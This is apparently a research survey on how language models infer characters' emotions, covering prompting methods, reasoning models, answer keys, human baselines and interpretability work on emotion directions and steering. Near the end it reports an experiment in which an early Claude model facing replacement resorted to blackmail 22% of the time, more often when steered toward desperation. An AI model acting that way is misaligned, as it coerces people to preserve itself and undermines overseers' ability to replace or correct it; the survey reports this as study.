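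Xu and colleagues tried both methods on OpenToM's attitude questions, where people had a macro F1 of 0.862:

| Model | Plain prompt | SimToM | Self-Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.476 | 0.404 | 0.529 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.410 | 0.416 | 0.458 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.544 | 0.488 | 0.617 |

Self-Ask helped all three models. With it, GPT-4-Turbo closed about 54% of the gap between guessing and the human score, up from about 40%. Asking it to reason step by step produced about half that gain. SimToM lowered the scores of two models. Xu and colleagues report GPT-4-Turbo's drop as statistically significant, but it is no larger than the typical variation between their samples of 50 stories, so the safer conclusion is that SimToM didn't help.

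SimToM raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 0.643 to 0.838 on first-order questions about whether a character thinks the object has moved, so the model could use the method. There are several likely reasons why it failed on attitudes.

First, the attitude question already includes the instruction to assume that the observer saw the move, so the filter has less to determine. If the observer actually left the room, a correct filter removes the event that the question is about.

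The filter also selects only events the character knows about, so it leaves out Amy's considerate nature and her mistaken idea of what Sam likes. A model can list everything Sam saw without addressing whether he knows why Amy took the duck.

Most importantly, the second stage of Xu and colleagues' prompt gives the model the filtered story and then the full story again, including Amy's good intentions. This tests whether listing the events a character knows about helps a model ignore the rest. Ignoring them is harder than answering from the filtered story alone.

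In the second stage, the model is told not to explain its answer, so it has to infer Sam's reaction from the event without writing out any reasoning. Self-Ask has the model write out its reasoning, which may account for part of the difference between the two methods.

Self-Ask mainly helped GPT-4-Turbo recognise positive attitudes. The model recognised 26% of them with the plain prompt, 19% with SimToM and 50% with Self-Ask, but it recognised no more than 20% of neutral attitudes with any of the three. With Self-Ask, all the positive attitudes that it still called negative came from stories with an unkind mover, so the method seems to have made the model's characteristic error less common without removing its cause. Self-Ask didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo recognise positive attitudes.

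Prompts that spell out what a character does *not* know may work better than Self-Ask. Jeon and Lee's prompt of this kind improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on attitudes more than twice as much as Self-Ask did, although the two results come from different studies.

### The dispute over reasoning models

Reasoning models often work through what each character believes before they answer, even without a special prompt. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, describe cases in which Claude does this, much as SimToM requires, and argue that reasoning makes models' answers more stable. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compares five reasoning models with four ordinary ones and finds no consistent advantage for the reasoning models.

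The comparison uses three benchmarks. The reasoning models did better in every pairing on ToMBench, which covers a wide range of mental states. Results were mixed on HiToM, which asks about beliefs up to the fourth order (for example, where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks an object is). The reasoning models did worse in every pairing on ToMATO.

*ToMATO* is the most interesting of the three for questions about feelings. To build it, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B play both characters in 753 conversations. Before each line, the model completed a private thought that began with a phrase such as "I feel", which the other character could not see. That thought became the correct answer, and the wrong options were other thoughts the same character had during the conversation.

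In one conversation, Liam presses his friend Ethan to say what is bothering him, and Ethan eventually admits that his restaurant is losing money. The question is how Liam feels when he says he can tell something is wrong. One answer option is that he is frustrated by Ethan's secrecy. Another is that he is relieved Ethan is finally opening up, but that fits a later moment. A model therefore has to recognise the feeling and place it at the right point in the conversation.

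*To Think or Not To Think* also gives separate scores for emotion questions:

| Ordinary model / reasoning model | ToMBench, ordinary | ToMBench, reasoning | ToMATO, ordinary | ToMATO, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o3 | 76.2% | 78.6% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 76.2% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 76.4% | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off / on | 67.4% | 70.2% | 73.2% | 70.6% |
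| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off / on | 69.5% | 74.3% | 74.9% | 75.0% |

On ToMBench, reasoning models scored 1 to 5 points higher on emotions than their non-reasoning counterparts. On ToMATO, o3 scored 3.5 points higher than its counterpart, Qwen3 32B scored the same with reasoning on or off, and the other three reasoning models each scored about 3 points lower. The Qwen3 results give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same model with reasoning switched on or off, whereas GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini are separate models.

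Shinoda and colleagues' human participants correctly answered 94% of first-order questions, about what a character feels, and 81% of second-order questions, about what one character thinks another feels. The best reasoning model, o3, scored lower than people on first-order questions, at about 87%, but higher on second-order ones, at about 86%. Each human figure comes from only 32 questions, so o3's second-order lead could easily be chance. Shinoda and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting and fine-tuning on the models in their own study, but neither brought them up to the human level.

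The claim that thinking longer makes models worse rests mainly on results from HiToM, which has no questions about emotions. There, o3's score fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. On ToMBench and ToMATO, changing the reasoning effort barely changed scores.

The researchers suggest that long deliberation leads a model away from a correct first impression. But they also limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust this setting. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, the length at which DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated. Some of these errors may be unfinished answers, since the same model often ran out of space in the StorySim tests described earlier. When the researchers made Qwen3 8B stop thinking after 1,500 tokens and answer, its HiToM score rose from 48% to 71%, which would fit either explanation.

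They also found that reasoning models tended to justify one of the options instead of working out the answer. Having the models reason before they were given the options helped on HiToM, where each question has one definite answer, but not on the other two benchmarks. In one ToMBench story, a girl smiles at another on a playground. Without the options, a model reasoned that the smile might mean they had agreed to go to the park, but that wasn't one of the options. A model can likewise reach a sensible interpretation of a character's feelings that the test's author didn't list.

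De Haan and colleagues used much shorter tests. They compared Claude with its thinking on and off, and tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Grok-3-mini. Some questions were new variations on Ullman's altered false-belief stories. Claude got 10 of 14 points on these with thinking and 7 without.

Four of the questions ask about a feeling. In three of them, Jake loves shoes and finds a box labelled "nike shoes" that contains toys. The model has to say whether he is delighted. He shouldn't be because, depending on the question, he can see through the box, a friend has told him about the toys, or he packed them himself. In the fourth, Jake is lost and finds a road sign but can't read, so he shouldn't feel relieved. Claude got full marks on all four with thinking, and half marks on two of them without it. Four questions are far too few to measure the benefit of thinking, but they are well designed because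 the label and the sign are misleading cues and the answer depends on what Jake knows.

DeepSeek-R1 lost half a mark on the version with the friend through an unusual mistake. It correctly reasoned that Jake believed his friend and so shouldn't be delighted, but then treated the statement it was supposed to judge, that he is delighted, as part of the story and answered "true".

De Haan and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps models find answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. For example, with thinking turned off, Claude said Jake would believe a false label he had written himself, then corrected itself when asked why. The researchers acknowledge they can't say how large the effect is.

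Some of their evidence also fits a different explanation. They cite benchmark results from another study in which OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the questions where the character's belief was true. GPT-4o scored 38.5% on the false-belief questions and 80.5% on the true-belief ones. The reasoning model did better on average, but it seems to have become too likely to treat characters as mistaken. Such a model might correctly ignore Amy's secret motive but also overlook something that Sam does know.

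The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Most of the evidence against step-by-step reasoning comes from deeply nested beliefs and a test that may have cut answers short. The evidence for it comes from stories of a few sentences, which give a model little to go back over. De Haan and colleagues also gave partial credit to models that corrected themselves. For emotions, the larger study supports a small benefit on ToMBench and no general benefit in conversations.

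### Keeping a record of what a character feels

Another remedy is to give the model notes on the character's earlier states of mind. This addresses the objection that models lack the background that a reader of the whole book has. *EvolvTrip* tests this remedy on LitCharToM, a set of 2,539 multiple-choice questions about 20 works, including *King Lear*, *The Scarlet Letter* and *Jude the Obscure*.

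GPT-4o prepares the notes by going through plot summaries and dialogue, one section of the plot at a time. The dialogue includes characters' private thoughts and actions. For each character, GPT-4o writes short statements with three parts: the character, the type of mental state, and its content. One of them is:

(King Lear, FeelsTowardsCordelia, wounded and betrayed by Cordelia's refusal to flatter King Lear)

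GPT-4o must leave out anything the character couldn't know. It also receives the character's earlier statements, so it can combine similar ones and update those that have changed. Each statement has a tag for its place in the plot, and the statements form a graph of how the character's mind develops. The model being tested then receives the relevant statements with the current part of the plot.

These are the changes in accuracy for five of the 16 models, in percentage points:

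| Model | Belief | Desire | Intention | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +5.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.2 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | +4.7 | +2.9 | +4.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | +2.6 | +5.0 | +6.4 |

The notes helped many of the models at least as much on emotion questions as on the others. However, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B gained almost nothing, which is hard to explain because both stronger and weaker models improved. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest emotion score with the notes, at 76.5%.

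Plain summaries of the earlier plot gave some models part of the same benefit. They raised GPT-4o mini's emotion score by 2.7 points without any notes, but lowered Qwen3 14B's by 3.5. A few statements about a character may work better for a smaller model than a long summary.

The notes may also give away answers, because GPT-4o used a character's earlier statements when it wrote the questions. One question asks what Siddhartha intends on his spiritual journey, and the correct option is to seek a deeper understanding of Atman (the true self) "beyond words and rituals". One of the statements for this scene says that he desires "to truly know Atman beyond words and rituals", so a model only has to match the phrases. Even without such overlaps, a note that Lear feels betrayed provides much of what the model is supposed to infer.

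A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers trained three small models to write the relevant statements before answering, then tested them on five books held back from training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this method raised accuracy by 3.5 to 6.4 points on beliefs but only 0.8 to 3.8 points on emotions. Fine-tuning on OpenToM also helped least on questions about feelings.

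All three models still scored below 60% on emotions. The five books also came from the same dataset, and GPT-4o wrote all the questions, so the gains may partly reflect familiarity with its style of question.

### Training models to connect what characters see and do

Newer training methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it imitate examples. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that SimpleToM revealed, where models correctly identify that Mary is unaware of the mouldy chips but still predict that she will report them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to write short if-then rules that connect what a character perceives to what they do.

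Reasoning with rules written by a model worked better on four theory-of-mind benchmarks than prompting, supervised fine-tuning or reasoning without rules. Rules written by models with at least 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) also improved GPT-4o mini's answers. This suggests that the rules contain useful information that isn't specific to the model that wrote them.

The same kind of reinforcement learning has not always worked. *To Think or Not To Think* describes an earlier study, ToM-RL, in which small models trained this way could do worse than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The rules may make the difference, since they give the model a specific connection to learn.

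This approach may not extend as well to feelings, because rules about feelings need more conditions. "If shoppers can't see the mould, they will pay" holds for almost anyone who wants the chips. "If someone takes your things without asking, you will be annoyed" works for Sam and his duck, but not for a character who hates the object or is glad that a friend borrowed it.

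## Whose answer counts as correct?

Whether a model looks better or worse than people depends partly on who supplied the correct answers and what the people had to do. Suppose Marta applies for a promotion and a colleague gets it. A test author who follows appraisal theory might list her emotion as disappointment, because she wanted the job and can't change the decision. If 20 annotators read the story, 11 might agree and 9 might say she is envious. A reader who remembers from an earlier chapter that Marta dreads managing people might say she is secretly relieved. If Marta is a real person, she might say she mostly felt ashamed.

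Each of these answers could serve as the key:

| Source of the key | Example | What a correct answer shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's rule | Fullness questions in OpenToM | The model's answer fits the rule | People may not react as the rule predicts |
| The annotators' majority | Amy's college applications | The model gives the most common answer | It counts every minority answer as a mistake |
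| Readers' interpretations | CharToM-QA | The model agrees with someone who was reading the book | Another careful reader may disagree |
| The person's own report | CAREBench | The model names what the person says they felt | The text may not contain enough to tell |

Changing the answer key can greatly change a model's score. In Gandhi and colleagues' stories about safety and expectation, a model that followed appraisal theory perfectly would have scored 100% against the author's rule but about 41% against people's answers.

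### What OpenToM's human score measures

OpenToM's human score of 0.862 on attitudes measures how well annotators agreed with each other, not with the answer key. In a separate check, three annotators independently labelled 100 stories. For each pair of annotators, Xu and colleagues treated one person's answers as the key for the other's and computed the macro F1. (Either person's answers can serve as the key, because swapping them only exchanges precision and recall.) The human score is the average over the three pairs.

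Each story probably had one attitude question. If so, the 87% agreement mentioned earlier means that 39 of the 300 pairs of answers differed. A story has two differing pairs when one annotator disagrees with the other two, and three when all three answers differ, so the annotators must have been unanimous on between 81 and 87 of the 100 stories.

Many studies compare each person with the majority instead, which would have produced a higher figure here. If nearly all the disagreements were two against one, each annotator would have agreed with the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote helps determine the majority.

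The human score of 0.862 shows that people with similar training mostly interpret these stories in the same way, so it is reasonable to expect a model to find most of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo's 0.544 is so much lower that no sensible way of computing the human score would close the gap. But this baseline could not show whether a newer model that scored 0.83 or 0.89 was worse or better than people, because the models had to match the benchmark's key, while the annotators only had to match one another.

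Three annotators are also too few to show how much readers in general vary. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators, who were computer science students, may have introduced bias because their backgrounds were similar. People who share an assumption will agree with one another even when it is wrong.

### Guessing the word a person used

A person's own report avoids some of these problems. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used about 33,700 extracts from Reddit posts, averaging 259 words, in which people described their own feelings with phrases such as "I feel guilty". The study hid the emotion word and had fourteen language models fill the gap. The hidden words cover 251 different emotions.

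The strictest measure counts only the exact word as correct. The other two use a published list that marks whether each word goes with each of eight basic emotions, such as anger and joy, and with positive and negative sentiment. One counts an answer as correct if all ten marks match those of the author's word, and the other gives partial credit as an F1 score.

| Model | Exact word | All ten marks | F1 on the marks |
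|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 38.8% | 0.711 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 31.0% | 38.3% | 0.723 |
| GPT-4o, with four similar examples | 36.4% | 43.6% | 0.738 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 33.8% | 0.675 |
| RoBERTa | 31.8% | 36.9% | 0.658 |
| Random marks | – | 0.1% | 0.322 |

Even with examples, GPT-4o found the exact word only about a third of the time. On a sample of 1,000 posts, adding about 1,000 words of context to the extract left its score at 35%.

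RoBERTa's result suggests that the exact-word measure depends a lot on phrasing. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 trained to fill in missing words, found the author's word as often as GPT-4o did. It seems unlikely that it understood the authors' situations equally well. It had more probably learned which words people tend to use in such sentences.

Many of the mismatches were also between near-synonyms. Models often wrote "grateful" where the author had written "thankful", and "afraid" for "scared". These count as errors even on the ten-mark measure, because the words in each pair have different marks in the word list. Some of the hidden words are barely emotions. "Tired" is the fifth most common, and "stuck" and "weak" also appear.

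Other mismatches were in the strength of the feeling, such as "angry" for "furious". The models also relied heavily on a few words, especially "anxious" and "frustrated", where people had written "restless", "irritated" or "disheartened". This could matter more for fiction, where the difference between a frustrated character and a disheartened one may be the point of a scene.

In some cases, the model and the author named quite different feelings. One author's sister had survived a dangerous pregnancy complication, and the author was also angry about new abortion laws. The hidden word was "sad" and GPT-4o predicted "relieved", but a reader could defend either answer.

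Shu and colleagues asked three experts in emotion research or counselling to judge 213 posts where GPT-4o's word and the author's had different marks. The experts did not know which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. They found both equally good for 5 posts and each gave a different verdict on the other 22. Their reasons for choosing GPT-4o's word were often that it was more specific or closer to a textbook definition. Their most common reason for choosing the author's word was that it fitted the rest of the post better.

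If the experts' votes were the answer key, nearly half of these "errors" would count as correct. The experts were judging which word suited the text, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o identified the authors' feelings better than the authors did. But a character in a story has no feelings outside the text, so for characters, which word suits the text is the more relevant question.

### How well strangers do

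Shu and colleagues did not ask other people to fill the gaps, so we cannot conclude from their scores that models are worse than people at this task. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did include other people in a similar study, *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* They asked 123 social media users in the US to upload their own posts and choose the emotions they had expressed from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six strangers and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each of the 729 posts. Three of the strangers shared the poster's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the poster on at least two of these.

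| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Strangers different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

People did badly, and the models did somewhat better, but only because their recall was higher. The models found more of the emotions that authors had chosen, but an emotion they named was no more likely to be right than one that similar strangers named.

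Majority voting may have put people at a disadvantage. If three strangers each choose a different emotion, no emotion has a majority and the group gets no credit. This probably explains why the median post had an F1 of zero for the strangers who differed from the author. Still, individual strangers averaged an F1 of only about 0.3 per post, so voting does not explain most of their difficulty.

Often the post didn't contain enough information to tell what its author felt. One author introduced a pet with the words "He's a ringneck dove" and reported feeling love, excitement and optimism. Everyone did much better when the author wrote "happy" or "thank you". Some authors also chose "neutral" for posts with clearly emotional language, which no reader could have predicted from the words.

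Strangers were much more accurate on the accounts in CAREBench, probably because the narrators had set out to describe an emotional event. They still named fewer emotions than the narrators did. For accounts with positive feelings, they chose an average of 3.4 positive emotions, compared with the narrators' 4.1. They also tended to judge events as more urgent than the narrators did.

When Sun and colleagues then gave the models the narrators' own explanations of how they had interpreted the events, all six models got better at predicting the narrators' appraisal ratings. But the F1 for emotions, averaged over stories, mostly didn't change significantly, though the macro F1 rose for most models. So some of the mismatch seems to come from how people choose emotion words, and better understanding of the situation would not remove it.

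A low score against people's own reports can mean that the model misunderstood, that the text left too much out, or that the person chose an unexpected word. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a score for human readers on the same texts.

### When readers disagree

A majority key also hides how many people chose each answer. In the earlier example of Amy, a model that always says "disappointed" gets full marks even though 7 of the 20 people chose "frustrated". To measure the difference, researchers can ask the model many times and compare its spread of answers with people's. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

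JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose emotion i, qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that were emotion i, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the model that always says "disappointed", it is about 0.20.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had labelled. Four smaller models each gave 40 answers per comment, at different randomness settings. The average divergence was 0.45 for Qwen3-8B, 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A version of RoBERTa trained on this kind of comment scored 0.30, though some of the 2,000 comments may have been in its training data.

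A narrow spread of answers only partly explains these large divergences. Even on comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, the four models' average divergences ranged from 0.31 to 0.56, so the models must often have chosen a different emotion or added others. Three of the four named disapproval far more often than people did. The human spread is also rough because it comes from so few people. A second group of annotators would also differ from the first, and the study doesn't report by how much.

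Comparing uncertainty is more informative. If a model recognised which comments people would disagree about, its answers should vary more on those comments. They did, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the trained RoBERTa. The models may be too small to represent the best ones, and their random variation has different causes from disagreement between people, as Inoshita and colleagues point out.

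They also found that models matched people best on emotions with obvious verbal signs, such as gratitude and love. Agreement was much weaker for nervousness and for "realization", the feeling of suddenly understanding something. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in social media posts. This is a bad sign for fiction, where a writer may show that someone is nervous without using any word for it.

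*Too Categorical to be Human* offers stronger evidence that models give a narrower range of reactions. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from people's and models' appraisal ratings. Its macro F1 was 0.26 with people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 with those of the eight models. One person's ratings for guilt can look much like another's for sadness, but the models' ratings for the two emotions were further apart. Different people rated different situations, which adds noise to the human data, but the researchers report that their results hold when they allow for this.

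The pattern does not seem to come from training models to be agreeable chatbots. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released versions from several stages of training. After the first stage, the model's ratings already varied less within each emotion than people's did, and later training on human preferences made little difference.

Models can reproduce more of the variety in readers' ratings if they are given the readers' different points of view. When Sun and colleagues gave four smaller models each reader's own explanation of an event, the models' average ratings moved closer to the readers'. This is a lot of help, because the explanation contains much of what the model has to predict. The equivalent for a novel would be giving the model several readers' notes on a scene before asking how readers might see it.

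### Which people are the comparison?

Most of the people in these studies live in the US or the UK. All of Li and colleagues' participants were in the US, and Sun and colleagues recruited in both countries. Inoshita and colleagues used only English texts. A model that matches people's answers on these tests may match only those of English-speaking readers.

The models in *Too Categorical to be Human* hardly changed the structure of their ratings when told to answer as people of particular nationalities, but the study cannot show how much those ratings should have changed. Its human participants were all in the US, and the researchers had removed references to particular cultures from the situations. Describing a personality did make the models' ratings more varied, but the descriptions that had the greatest effect also moved the ratings further from those of people in general.

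In Li and colleagues' study, strangers who resembled the author had a small but statistically significant advantage. Telling the models the author's age group, gender and race barely changed their scores.

Studies in other languages don't fill the gap. The gratitude study described earlier had only Chinese participants, so it cannot separate the effects of culture from those of the stories. GPT-4 scored the same on a faux pas test in English and German, which shows that it could handle both languages, but both versions used the same kind of scoring key. A direct test would give the same stories to readers in several countries and compare the model's answers with the spread of answers in each group. Some of the stories would be set in a culture that only some of the readers know.

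## What models' internal representations show

A correct answer on a test does not show how the model reached it. A model may answer that a widow is grieving because it represents her grief internally, or only because it has learned that "urn" and "funeral" often appear near words for grief. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers examine the numbers a model computes while processing a story, then change them to see whether its answers change.

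### How researchers find an emotion inside a model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers with 2,048 numbers per token. A single number usually means little on its own, so researchers look for a *direction*, a pattern across all of the numbers that grows stronger when the text involves a certain emotion.

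The simplest way to find a direction for an emotion in a model's activations is to compare averages. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (3, 2) in stories about frightened characters and (1, 2) in stories about other emotions. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a fear direction of (2, 0), so only the first activation affects the fear score. A new story with activations of (2.5, 7) therefore scores higher on fear than one with (0.5, 7).

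A direction found this way also picks up general features of language. Researchers therefore run neutral texts through the model, find the main patterns p₁, p₂ and so on in which those texts differ from one another, and remove these from the emotion direction u:

v = u − (u·p₁)p₁ − (u·p₂)p₂ − …

A high score on v shows only that the activations contain information about fear. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add the direction while the model is reading, or subtract it:

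new activations = old activations + β × v

In a method called steering, researchers multiply a direction by a number, β, and add the result to the model's internal activations. If a positive β makes the model more likely to say that a character is afraid, and a negative β makes it less likely, the direction affects the answer.

### Adding and removing appraisals

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for both emotions and appraisals, which are how a person sees an event. They gave ten open models people's descriptions of events in their own lives, such as "A housemate came at me with a knife". The writers had also named their emotion and rated their appraisals of the event. The models picked the writer's emotion from 13 options at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for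 outside readers and 7% for guessing.

The researchers copied a model's activations for one event into its processing of another. From about the middle layers onwards, this often transferred the first event's emotion, so the models seem to determine the emotion roughly halfway through their layers.

They then steered Llama 3.2 1B with directions for individual appraisals. Adding the pleasantness direction at layer 9 made the model answer joy and pride more often, and subtracting it led to more answers of sadness, guilt and anger. Adding the direction for "someone else caused this" increased answers of anger, and subtracting it increased answers of guilt.

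The result for blame is more informative than the one for pleasantness. Adding pleasantness might simply push a model towards positive words, but anger and guilt are both negative, and in appraisal theory they differ in who is responsible. The evidence for combined appraisals is less clear. When the researchers added pleasantness and someone else's responsibility together, the paper's main text reports more pride and no joy, while a figure caption reports more joy. Joy would fit appraisal theory better, because people are usually proud of things they did themselves.

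The experiment also illustrates why finding a direction doesn't show that the model uses it to answer. Appraisals were easy to detect near the final layers, but changing them there had no effect on the model's answer.

Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may accompany emotions inside the model without producing them. They also analysed only the events that a model had got right, so their results help explain correct answers but not the errors described in earlier sections. They steered appraisals in only the smallest of the ten models.

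### Stories that never name the emotion

A direction for anger is weaker evidence of understanding if it only detects words like "furious". Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, argues that earlier studies, including the one by Tak and colleagues, could not rule this out because their texts contained such words. Some of Tak and colleagues' texts, such as the sentence about the housemate, name no emotion, but they did not test these separately from the texts that do.

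Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes without emotion words or descriptions of anyone's inner state. In one, a woman's kitchen table is set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, and a man's photo beside a small urn. The scenes cover eight emotions in three settings each. Grief, for example, follows a death, the end of a career or a break-up. Keeman trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models, each in two versions. These are the results for the versions trained to follow instructions:

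| Model | Emotional or neutral? | Which emotion, with emotion words | Which emotion, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The scores are AUROCs, which give the probability that a text with the feature scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier detected emotional scenes almost perfectly even when they contained no emotion words, and it could do this within the first 40% of the layers. Vivid writing does not explain this, because the classifier labelled none of 24 detailed but neutral scenes as emotional. Identifying which emotion a scene conveyed was slightly harder without emotion words, especially for the smallest model.

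That model also needed more of its layers when the text had no emotion words. Keeman disabled the attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, in one layer at a time. Accuracy fell by more than 20% for only one of the 16 layers when the text contained emotion words, but for 12 when it didn't. This suggests that emotion words provide a shortcut, and that without them the model has to combine information from the whole scene.

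Keeman concludes that detecting emotion and identifying it are separate mechanisms, but the supporting evidence from copying activations is hard to interpret. Keeman copied activations from a text about one emotion into the processing of a scene about another, and all 17 attempts succeeded. According to Keeman, the copy carried a general signal that something emotional was happening, which helped the model read the scene correctly. But the paper defines success as an answer that moves towards the *copied* emotion, which would mean that the copy did carry a specific emotion. Detection and identification might also differ simply because choosing among eight emotions is harder than telling emotional from neutral.

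A further weakness is that Keeman wrote all the scenes alone, and no panel of readers confirmed which emotion each one conveys.

### How far word associations can go

Even when a story leaves out the emotion word, a model could still rely on word association, because stories about grief share other words, such as "funeral" and "photo". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much word association alone can achieve. He used fixed word vectors, which give each word one list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. A story's score comes from the average of its words' vectors, ignoring their order, so "Amy hid the duck from Sam" and "Sam hid the duck from Amy" get the same score.

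Even this crude method distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, on stories written with instructions never to name the emotions. Keeman's scores without emotion words were higher, but they come from different texts, so the gap does not measure how much a language model adds. Barenholtz points out that language models still do clearly better on several tests of other kinds of information, and that his comparison doesn't cover steering.

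Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic develops. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude write short stories in which a character experiences each one. By Barenholtz's account, Claude wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, and it had to convey the feeling through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation, without using the emotion word or a direct synonym. The researchers then ran the stories back through Claude to find a direction in its internal activations for each emotion.

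Across a large collection of other documents, each direction was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. Fixed word vectors might produce much of the same pattern. The results of a second test are harder to explain by word association. The researchers took a message in which a user says they have taken a certain dose of Tylenol and asks for advice, and varied only the number. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active just before Claude replied, and the "calm" direction became less active. Since the other words stayed the same, the change must come from what the number means in that situation.

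Steering also affected Claude's behavior in an Anthropic experiment, which placed an early version of the model in a fictional company where it was about to be replaced and had discovered a manager's affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time, and adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail more common. The direction therefore influences what Claude does and doesn't only reflect the words it has read. But the experiment tested Claude's own choices, so it doesn't show that adding "desperate" would change Claude's answer about how a character feels, which is closer to what Tak and colleagues tested.

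There is good evidence that models represent emotion concepts that generalise beyond emotion words, but weaker evidence that they work out a particular character's feeling from that character's situation. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) raise a related objection to Anthropic's interpretation in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*. They think a consistent pattern for fear looks more like a learned concept than a flexible emotional process, because people appraise the same event differently. A stable concept of fear is no drawback for reading stories, since human readers need one too, but the model has to be flexible about when it applies that concept.

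The stories about Amy's college applications would be a good test. When the state college accepts her, a direction for disappointment should be active if she wanted the private college, but not if she wanted the state one. The two versions contain almost the same words, so fixed word vectors could barely distinguish them.

### The same structure in other models

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated part of Anthropic's study on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, again without naming them. The researchers then looked at the main way in which the 171 directions differed from one another. At the best layer, this correlated with people's ratings of how positive or negative the emotions are at 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma, compared with 0.81 for Claude.

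The second most important difference was a much weaker match for arousal (how intense and energetic an emotion is). The correlation was 0.66 for Claude but at most 0.45 for the open models, and no more than about 0.2 when the stories came from Apertus. Some of what researchers find inside a model therefore depends on the stories they use.

The replication shows that similar structure is not unique to Claude. But separating positive from negative emotions is a much coarser distinction than telling disappointment from envy, and Barenholtz notes that earlier work had recovered ratings of both positivity and arousal from fixed word vectors. Van der Ben and colleagues did not steer the models, so they can't say whether either model uses the structure.

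Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested whether emotion directions carry over to text that people wrote. They derived the directions from artificial sentences rewritten to express different emotions, then applied them to eight collections that included Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The average similarity between the directions in English and in other languages was 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 means identical. However, classifiers that used the directions identified the right emotion only about 40% to 47% of the time, so sharing emotion concepts across languages evidently doesn't make it easy to apply those concepts to real writing.

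### Whose feeling a direction follows

Anthropic found that Claude's emotion directions are mostly "local", meaning they reflect whichever emotion matters most for the text Claude is processing or about to write. When Claude writes a story, the directions temporarily track the character's emotions, and may return to those of Claude's own role in the conversation with the user once the story ends. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" direction was active while Claude read the manager's pleading emails, and again when Claude reasoned about its own situation.

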